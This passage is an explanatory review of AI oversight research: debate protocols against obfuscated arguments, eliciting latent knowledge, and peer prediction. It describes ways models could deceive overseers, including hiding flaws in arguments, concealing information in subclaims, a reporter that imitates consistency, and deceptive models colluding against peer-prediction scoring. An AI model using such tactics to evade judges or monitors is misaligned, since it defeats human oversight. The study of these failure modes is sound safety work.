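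*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* is more optimistic about exposing wrong ideologies. It argues that people have almost always done so by noticing that the ideologies clashed with new observations. Its example is the moral defense of slavery, which clashed with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea came from outside the ideology. A defender of slavery could also have restored consistency by rejecting universal rights, because consistency alone doesn't determine which of the two beliefs to give up.

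## Can a debate be judged correctly when nobody can find the flaw?

A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument because the rules require the opponent to name a false claim, and the opponent doesn't know which claim is false. Researchers have changed the rules in two ways. Doubly-efficient debate requires the debater to write out the whole argument in steps so simple that the opponent can find a false one, and prover-estimator debate removes the requirement that the opponent find one.

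### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, considered problems that a person could judge by checking enough small steps. An example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole review. Wherever it depends on human judgment, such as whether a study has clear flaws in its method, she predicts what a person would decide.
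2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Bob can always find a false step, because he too can predict human judgments and go through the text from beginning to end. If the problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation, whereas in the PSPACE theorem the honest debater might need that much.

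The drawback is that T counts steps a person could follow. A model may answer quickly by using shortcuts it learned in training, while a justification that a person could check might be as long as the training data. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this work by spelling out only the disputed parts, but then Alice can hide a flaw again.

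*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to keep the recursion. Suppose Alice claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048. Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product, which he already knows. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably doesn't know where the factors of RSA-2048 are either.

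This works only if Bob can make a similar problem with a known answer, and for some problems, making one is as hard as solving one. The post's counterexample is the kind of puzzle that cryptocurrency miners solve, where they must find an input that makes a cryptographic function produce a particular output. A commenter pointed out that Alice could admit ignorance about Bob's number and still claim to know about the original. The reply was that nobody had found a useful way to define when two problems are similar enough for the admission to count against her.

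### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave Bob an easier job. As the "estimator", he gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of being true. Alice, the "prover", then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. In the revised version of July 2026, a debate runs like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false, and Bob gives the probability that it is true. A random draw with that probability then comes out "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
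2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim they came from.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
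5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses by the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob is like a bookmaker and Alice is like a gambler. The bookmaker has to offer odds that the gambler can't beat, but he doesn't need to know which horse will win.

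Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to guess which one was false, but now he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true.

Alice picks one subclaim and splits it into ten parts in the same way. There is a 10% chance that she has picked the false subclaim, in which case one of its ten parts is false. Each part therefore has a 1% chance of being false, so Bob is 99% confident in each. His estimates are consistent because the ten separate 1% chances add up to his earlier 10% doubt about the subclaim.

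The table shows what happens when Alice says that Bob's last probability is too low and a person then judges the claim. It leaves out the rising stakes.

| Number of splits | Bob's probability | Usual result for Alice | Rare result for Alice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Gains 0.1 in 90% of debates | Loses 0.9 in 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 99% | Gains 0.01 in 99% | Loses 0.99 in 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | Gains 0.001 in 99.9% | Loses 0.999 in 0.1% | 0 |

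More splitting helped Alice under the old rules because Bob reached the false claim less often, but here it only reduces her usual gain. She also gets nothing from the opening draw, because Bob gave the main claim a probability of zero. She would have earned the opening reward by admitting that it was false.

### Why Bob doesn't need to know the truth

If Alice knew which subclaim was false, she could choose it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. She would be rewarded for exposing a flaw in her own argument, even though her answer to the main question was wrong. Bob therefore has to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

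Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this with tests. A test takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a set of true-or-false answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. It may use Alice's abilities a few times. Bob's probabilities pass if, for every such test, the average result is nearly the same whether the answers are the true ones or random draws from his probabilities. Alice's reward depends only on her own moves and some arithmetic, so it is one of these tests, and she has no profitable bet if Bob's probabilities pass.

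The proof that Bob can do this starts with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If one of Alice's tests can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them slightly in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of corrections, none of her tests can distinguish them, so a Bob not much larger than Alice is enough. However, nobody could carry out these corrections, because each one requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

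Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same set of abilities, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. Irving thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can read her thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, the guarantee fails.

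### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved both soundness, which guarantees that a false answer does not win, and completeness, which guarantees that a true answer can win. Both guarantees depend on the number of splits, d, and on ρ, a measure of how much small doubts about the subclaims can change the conclusion.

- **Soundness:** Whatever Alice does, some Bob can keep her average reward to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η gets smaller as Bob uses more computation.
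- **Completeness:** If Alice answers honestly, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. This requires that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument has a stability of ρ or better.

For example, with ρ = 2 and three splits, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. An Alice who answers 80% of questions correctly earns at most 0.05 plus η. The Alice who is always right therefore earns more as long as η is less than 0.0125.

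Soundness doesn't require a stable argument or subclaims that anyone can answer. However much Alice obfuscates, Bob can still keep her from gaining on average. But an honest Alice whose only arguments are unstable may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable for their protocol, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

The theorems guarantee that Alice does best on average, over many debates, by answering correctly. A single debate can still reward a false answer, and the judge may be unable to tell which debater is right about a particular question. A further theorem covers training in which Bob adapts fully to each version of Alice. If this training settles into an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them.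 In the example above, a guarantee of 95% accuracy would require each condition to fail on at most one question in 1,600.

### Why a chain of ten steps is unstable

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of its conclusion only slightly. It is ρ-stable if a doubt of at most ε about each subclaim cannot produce a doubt of more than ρ·ε about the conclusion.

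Consider a conclusion that depends on ten steps, all of them necessary. A doubt of 5% about each step has very different effects depending on how the doubts overlap:

| How the ten doubts overlap | Doubt about the conclusion |
|---|---|
| The steps are all true or all false together | 5% |
| The steps are independent | 40% |
| At most one step is ever false | 50% |

If ten doubts of 5% each are independent, they combine to about 40%, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. But Bob chooses how the doubts overlap, so the definition has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 50%. The chain therefore has ρ = 10.

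A dishonest Bob can exploit this. Suppose that Alice's claim is true and Bob says it is only 50% likely. If her argument is a chain, he can justify this by giving each step a 95% chance of being true and claiming that no two steps can both be false. His probabilities are consistent, and when Alice picks a step and the judge confirms it, she gains only 0.05, even though Bob's probability for the whole claim was off by 0.5.

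Now suppose that Alice instead has ten pieces of evidence, all true, and the claim holds if more than half of them are. The claim fails only if at least five pieces are false together, so Bob has to doubt each one by 25% to justify his 50%. The table assumes one split and stakes that double each round, from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1:

| Alice's average reward when she is right | Ten necessary steps | Majority of ten pieces |
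|---|---|---|
| If Bob is honest | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| If Bob says 50%: opening draw | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| If Bob says 50%: judge's verdict | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| If Bob says 50%: total | 0.175 | 0.375 |

Lying about the chain helps Bob because it lowers Alice's reward from 0.25 to 0.175, but lying about the majority hurts him because it raises her reward to 0.375.

Raising the stakes tenfold each round would make lying about the chain unprofitable too, but after three splits it would shrink the reward for honesty to 1/10,000, compared with 1/16 when the stakes double. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which for three splits is about 1,000 for the chain and 8 for the majority. A tree with ten branches and three levels has 1,000 leaf claims, so for the chain the protocol does no better than letting Bob guess.

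Another obstacle is how much computation Bob may need. The proven upper bound grows with 1/η², and η has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Bob may need less computation than the bound allows, as in the simple case above, where he only had to divide by ten. But in general the theorem is practical only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time.

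Evidence that supports a claim by majority isn't always stable either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies find that a drug works. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. By the same calculation, if only 55% of the studies support the drug, ρ is 11, slightly worse than for the ten-step chain.

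### Can voting repair an unstable argument?

Brown-Cohen and Irving described a repair based on a technique that John von Neumann developed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Alice supports each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote. They reported a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims that people judge.

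The benefit can be large. Suppose each step in the chain of ten has three pieces of evidence, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the doubt about the conclusion falls from 40% to 7%. With five pieces per step, it falls to about 1%.

If the three pieces are always wrong together, voting leaves the doubt at 40%. The protocol has no step that checks for independence. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, and left the question open.

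The revised paper leaves out this result. According to the revised paper, the original main theorem contained an error because of how it defined stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the fourth subclaim if the first three are true. The new definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows the doubts to overlap in any way. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

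The correction makes voting much less useful for a chain. A dishonest Bob can give each of three pieces of evidence a 5% doubt and claim that they always fail in pairs. The majority then fails 7.5% of the time, more often than a single piece would. Even if the evidence is independent, the rules don't force Bob to treat it that way. The chain also still has ρ = 10, however well Alice supports each step. So the corrected theory favors arguments in which many pieces of evidence bear directly on the conclusion, as in the drug example, over long chains with a vote at each step.

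### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes, whose 2020 experiments had exposed the problem, replied in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In particular, Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original examples.

Barnes and Christiano had asked how to distinguish a class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes pointed out that nobody had denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But this also excludes honest arguments, and prover-estimator debate still excludes many of them. Barnes read the stability condition as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that requires every step to be correct. The corrected definition gives a long chain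 a large ρ instead of excluding it outright, but the practical result is similar. If all of the roughly 30 claims in a partly written honest physics tree were necessary, ρ would be about 30 for those claims alone.

Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment, and the post acknowledges that the work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The 2026 revision has the same title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

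Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why this shouldn't significantly change the views of people who had worried about false answers winning. This is a fair point in the protocol's favor, because training under the old rules could reward a model for obfuscating, whereas here a suitable Bob can remove that reward. But Barnes is right about the original problem, because on a subject where every honest argument is unstable, training with this protocol would give a model little incentive to tell the truth.

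Barnes saw two kinds of hope. One is that the problem rarely arises in practice:

- It may be hard to construct obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims. Barnes found it plausible that the recipe from 2020 doesn't work if the debaters' knowledge has a certain amount of structure.
- There may usually be a short, stable argument for the truth. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

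Barnes thought the second idea had clear exceptions, though perhaps rare ones. For example, a model that has learned two languages from separate texts, without any translations, may translate well between them but have no short argument for why a particular translation is right.

The other hope is a protocol that accepts an argument only if the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would accept the proof behind a primality test but not a list of ranges said to contain no factors. It could accept long chains of reasoning if the debaters understood their structure. It still wouldn't elicit knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can understand.

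Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, however many there are, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would deal with many long chains of mathematical reasoning, but it wouldn't help with a long chain of informal reasoning about physics or law.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters?

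In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, whose correct answers are known. They trained both the prover and the estimator, starting from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the leaf claims several times and took a majority vote.

Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts, and updated the prover only every fifth round. This roughly follows the theory, in which Bob adapts to each version of Alice. But in the theory, Bob tries to minimize Alice's reward, whereas they trained the estimator directly on the verdicts.

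Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from its starting point stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed it. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days.

A sample debate shows how poorly the models performed. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though its prompt contained the passage.

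Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, not merely to scale. But they also list the small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. A prover that can't split a claim into relevant parts isn't yet playing the game that the theorems describe, and all of these models are far weaker than today's best. The results do illustrate a gap in the theory, which shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one.

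The experiment also couldn't have detected obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no test with hidden flaws and recorded no measure of obfuscation. They recommend running such a test only once the basic training works.

Other trials have used simpler forms of debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that its training made judges more accurate, whereas earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant improvement.

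The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which adding a critic modestly improved accuracy, would also have been a poor test for obfuscation. The judge and the critic both saw Alice's entire solution, and she didn't break it into a tree too large to read. A flaw that the critic couldn't find might have led the judge to accept a wrong answer. But judges also accept wrong answers for other reasons, such as ignoring a good critique, and accuracy figures don't show which of these happened.

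Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that their cap on the length of critiques may also have prevented some substantive ones. Prover-estimator debate would prevent the critic from using rhetoric, since Bob only gives probabilities. But Alice still writes the subclaims, and debaters might hide information in them, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

In the exchange with Barnes, Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation, which left researchers with little reason to study it closely. Barnes wanted experiments that use well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and that aim for very reliable verdicts. Researchers who aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so they have few resources for each one and have to keep it shallow.

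Pfau proposed questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which one the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural for a textbook, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

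## What would rule out a coherent but false labeling?

Prover-estimator debate can remove the reward for hiding a flaw, but a coherent false labeling may not have one. Ruling out such a labeling takes information beyond the consistency conditions. Collin Burns, lead author on the contrast-consistent search (CCS) work, has argued that very little extra information might be needed.

### A short list of candidates

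Burns's argument rests on four hypotheses about a future language model that knows things people don't:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that satisfy the same logical conditions as truth. To predict text, it often helps to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would think so. It rarely helps to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt asks.
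2. Researchers can list these features. They could find one with a method like CCS, then look for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. One feature on the list is what the model itself believes.
4. A few more bits of information, which need not come from human labels, pick that feature out.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a well-chosen question halves the list of candidates. Picking one of eight candidates therefore takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten. Burns expected one to three bits to remain and thought that even ten would not be very different.

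Without such a list, choosing among the labelings that tie under the CCS loss takes a thousand bits for a thousand questions. Farquhar and colleagues objected that a model may represent the beliefs of very many groups and people, but choosing among even a million candidates would take only 20 bits. The harder problems are making sure that the list is complete and getting bits that distinguish the model's belief from the candidates most similar to it.

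Burns's case for the third hypothesis starts with a prompt of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough text predictor should continue with correct answers if it can, and to do that it has to represent whether an answer is correct. Burns put the chance that future models will represent truth in a usable way at 75% to 80%. Most of that probability came from the possibility that researchers could easily modify a model to do so.

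### A test based on confidence

The labeling most likely to be mistaken for the model's beliefs is "what a human would say". Burns proposed telling the two apart with questions that are too hard for people, a test that doesn't require anyone to know the answers. On those questions, a feature that tracks human opinion should give probabilities close to 50%, because people don't know, while the model's own belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

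CCS already partly applies this test through its confidence term, but that term favors every confident feature equally. The test can rule out the beliefs of a human who admits uncertainty, but not those of a dogmatic one, because an ideology with an answer to everything would look as much like knowledge as the model's belief does.

Burns also considered a model that represents what a deceptive AI would say. Such an AI would have to keep track of when it was lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the activations behind its own answers than from those behind the honest ones. Researchers could measure the difference. Burns offered this only as a rough sketch.

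### How simply is truth represented?

Paul Christiano replied that the outcome depends mainly on how simply a model represents truth, and much less on whether a method uses labels. If truth corresponds to a single direction in the activations, then "report the truth" is a much simpler rule than "work out which answer will look true". A search limited to simple rules will tend to find it, and stricter consistency checks should eliminate the other rules that remain. But ordinary training on labels would then work too, since it also favors simple rules.

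Christiano therefore saw no reason to withhold labels that people already have. He thought the unsupervised methods were more useful as a check, because a method that does well only with labels has probably overfitted to them. Burns replied that the broader aim was to find enough properties of truth that only one feature has them all, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with that.

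Christiano is right that requiring a simple probe helps a lot, since such a probe can't express every labeling. This makes contrived rules less likely, but the probe can still find other things that the model represents simply, such as the fictional expert's opinions that CCS picked up in Chinchilla.

It is also uncertain whether models will keep representing truth in a simple way. Christiano thought this more likely than not, at least for some time after models surpass people, but he saw no clear reason why a model that understands things people don't would represent sentences about those things simply. A Go-playing program, for instance, learns a great deal without reading any true sentences.

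### An imitator that stays consistent

An argument from 2021 describes a rival that might pass every consistency check. Christiano and colleagues gave the predicting model in their camera example a second part, the reporter, which uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether a diamond is still safe. They compared two reporters:

- The direct translator finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
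- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

Like the two models trained on weather reports, they agree wherever people can check. Any mistake in the labels even favors the simulator, because the simulator would copy it.

Checking for consistency across cases seems like a way to detect the simulator. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The picture later rips in one version but not in another that is almost identical.

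| Is the diamond still there? | The picture rips | The picture holds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | No | No |
| Human simulator | No | Yes |
| Consistent imitator | No | Yes, because the thief gave up |

The simulator's answers look suspicious side by side, since a rip in a picture shouldn't determine whether a theft took place. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that plays what they call the "look consistent game". It gives whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply, and it can invent a difference between the two cases to explain its answers, as in the last row.

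They suspected that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Whether training would find it depends on how much computation it needs. A consistent imitator has to account for many possible comparisons, so answering honestly might take less computation. But the computation the imitator needs depends mostly on how people reason, and doesn't grow as the predicting model gets more complex.

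If the model calculates in terms of atoms, its reporter needs a complicated rule to translate those calculations into the number of people in a room. This is a reason to doubt that the truth will always be the simplest option. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, though, and weren't predicting that models will be like this. They called their argument far from watertight, and thought that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

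The diamond example is also a problem for the confidence test. A person who watches the undamaged picture confidently believes that the diamond is safe. Even when people would be unsure, an imitator needn't answer 50%. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that picks one possible world at random from those that fit what people can see, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers would be confident and consistent with one another.

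### Which candidates can trusted labels remove?

A trusted label removes every candidate that gets it wrong. Suppose that four candidates remain and that people can check two sums but not a third, harder question:

| Candidate | Sum a professor got right | Sum a professor got wrong | Question people can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | Right | Right | Right |
| The reverse of what it believes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
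| What the professor says | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
| What a human would say | Right | Right | Wrong |

A single label on the second sum is enough to rule out both the reversed labeling and the professor. Labeling more sums can't rule out "what a human would say", because it differs from the model's belief only on questions that nobody can label.

A few labels are enough to rule out the false candidates if those candidates disagree with the truth on ordinary questions. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and each false one has an independent 50% chance of getting any given label right. After 17 labels on random questions, the chance that any false candidate has matched every label is under 1%. If the candidates are noisy, one wrong answer shouldn't eliminate a candidate, and comparing their accuracy takes more labels.

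Wrong labels are more dangerous than too few labels, since one wrong label could rule out the true labeling. Christiano and colleagues suggested penalizing an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than some alternative, and rechecking any label that has an unusually large effect on the reporter.

In easy-to-hard training, people label easy examples, train or prompt a model with them, and hope that it also answers hard questions truthfully. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model prompted with easy problems, such as third-grade ones, did almost as well on college problems as one prompted with college problems. This is good evidence that easy labels can show a model which task to do. But people know the answers to college problems, so a model that imitates a well-educated person would pass this test too.

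### Do easy labels and consistency work better together?

Canavan and colleagues tested both kinds of method, and combinations of them, on three challenges that they expect in real use:

| Challenge | Data | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is more salient than truth | Math solutions, political statements, news comments | Llama 3.1 8B | Most methods followed the more salient feature |
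| Most training examples have the same label | Math solutions, computer commands | Llama 3.1 8B, and also 70B for the commands | Most methods did badly on the commands |
| Some questions have no correct answer | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | Llama 3.1 70B | Every method was overconfident about politics |

The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapping from the model's own earlier answers. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. None of the methods could use the correct answers to the hard questions, except to decide which end of a probe counted as "true". Earlier tests of CCS made the same exception.

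**Unbalanced data.** Someone who wants to detect rare misbehavior will mostly have examples of good behavior. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten commands, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. In the malicious sequences, the model secretly tried to download and run a dummy malware file. They scored each method by how often it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

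When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama model. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it had learned only from the number comparisons. With the smaller model it scored 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

These scores may partly reflect who wrote the commands rather than whether they were malicious. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score higher by recognizing that model's commands. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the weak results on balanced data to salient features such as answer length.

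A good method should give confident scores to arithmetic claims and uncertain scores to claims with no settled answer, such as that the right to bear arms is a foundation of liberty. Canavan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of claim and measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math. An ideal method would get close to 100%, and one that treats both kinds alike would get 50%. Several methods scored above 0.8 on the math, but none that worked without the correct labels reached 60% on this measure.

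The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to tell math from politics, while bootstrapping marked all the liberal answers as correct. This weakens the case for Burns's confidence test, at least with these methods, because confidence didn't show that a question had a correct answer.

Canavan and colleagues then tried two improvements. The first combined many probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. In one version, each probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the running total on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This can fail if most probes respond to the same misleading feature, because the vote then reinforces it.

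The second improvement used labels for easy questions to choose among features found without labels. One method trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and on the correct labels for the number comparisons. Another weighted the probes in an ensemble by their scores on the number comparisons, so a probe that scored 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one that scored 0.6.

Both ideas helped only sometimes. On the political statements, ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods whose answers matched factual accuracy better than political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy. The same ensembles failed on the news comments, where only bootstrapping gave answers that clearly matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity when the prompt asked about explicitness. Canavan and colleagues concluded that no method was reliable across the challenges, and warned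 that such failures could go unnoticed until they did serious damage.

The study doesn't rule out better combinations. Canavan and colleagues tested no method that fine-tunes the model, and in their main experiments they took all the easy labels from number comparisons, which have little in common with political facts or malware. Labels from a more closely related task might rule out more of the rival labelings. They also left out models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

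### Can several models keep one another honest?

Peer prediction comes from economics, where it rewards people for honest reports that nobody can verify, such as reviews. In the classic version, a report earns more the better it predicts what another randomly chosen person reports. If everyone else is honest, a person earns the most by being honest too. This makes honesty an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that it is only one of many. If everyone gives the same uninformative answer, they can earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

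The same problem arises when researchers reward AI models only for agreeing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that a model can then get a higher reward by endorsing an answer it has correctly identified as wrong. They replaced agreement with a score that compares two models' labels over several answers. If both models mark *a* answers correct and *d* answers incorrect, only the first marks *b* correct, and only the second marks *c* correct, the score is the determinant *ad* − *bc*.

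Take ten answers, five of which are correct:

| How the two models label the answers | a | b | c | d | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and always right | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Both are honest but make some mistakes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Both mark every answer correct | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reverse the truth | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Both follow the same unrelated rule | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

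Blind agreement now earns nothing, which solves the problem of uninformative answers. But the actual reward multiplies the determinants from two separate batches of answers, so a model that reverses the truth loses nothing, even if it is the only one doing so, because −25 times −25 equals 25 times 25. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their proof. As with CCS, someone has to specify which label means "true".

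The last row is a more serious problem, because it is a coherent false labeling and it beats honest models that make mistakes. Chen and colleagues exclude it by assuming in their theorem that the models' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. They consider this natural because the models process each answer separately. But models that have learned from much of the same text can make the same mistakes without communicating. Chen and colleagues' training method also keeps each model close to a starting point that they assume is truthful.

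In their experiments, three models with about 7 billion parameters judged a fourth model's answers. The majority vote was 87.0% accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative. Much of the gain came from weaker models catching up, since the strongest rose only from 82.9% to 85.0%. On GPQA, a much harder science test with four options per question, the vote was 22.5% accurate, which was better than the alternatives but below the 25% expected from random guessing.

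*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows another weakness in methods that ask for yes-or-no reports. The usual theory assumes that each participant also observes only a yes or a no. When participants instead have a degree of confidence and must choose a cutoff for "yes", most of the equilibria in several well-known methods disappear. Language models have degrees of confidence, so guarantees from the simpler theory may not apply to them. Frongillo and colleagues designed a method with more stable cutoffs, but the designer still has to choose among those cutoffs.

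Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to full written answers. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then estimates it again after reading another participant's answer to the same question. The second participant earns

log P(target answer | its own answer) − log P(target answer).

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the estimate falls to 10%, the reward is about −0.7. Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models have the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, a weaker guarantee holds when there are many participants and experts from the same population.

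The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it using rewards from a 0.135-billion-parameter expert, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. In separate tests, models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert relies more on what the participants tell it because it can't work out the answer alone, so the harm from a misleading answer is easier to see.

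However, the theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone. In one test with four participants, the scores penalized a single deceiver but favored deception when two or three participants were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted deception better, though its results were mixed when three of the four deceived. Training several copies of one model could easily produce a deceptive majority, because the copies are likely to learn the same things. Participants that share a false belief could also all report it honestly, without any deception.

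The method's accuracy also varied by subject and by the choice of expert. Across mathematical topics, the correlation between average scores and true accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with worse answers. Scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated at 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated at −0.16. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. Peer prediction therefore still needs some trusted labels, and an expert that does well on questions people can check may do badly on the rest.

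## Can either failure be fixed without the other's remedy?

Models that share a false belief can defeat both peer prediction and debate by confirming one another's answers. Prover-estimator debate partly remedies hidden flaws without requiring anyone to learn which of a model's beliefs are true. But it relies on sound verdicts from the judge, and sometimes on independent evidence, and a coherent false belief can undermine both. An elicitation method that worked would expose obfuscated arguments without an opponent, though it wouldn't locate their flaws. The worked examples that follow, and the conclusions about applying each remedy to the other failure, are original inferences except where they draw on a named work.

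### Two debaters with the same false belief

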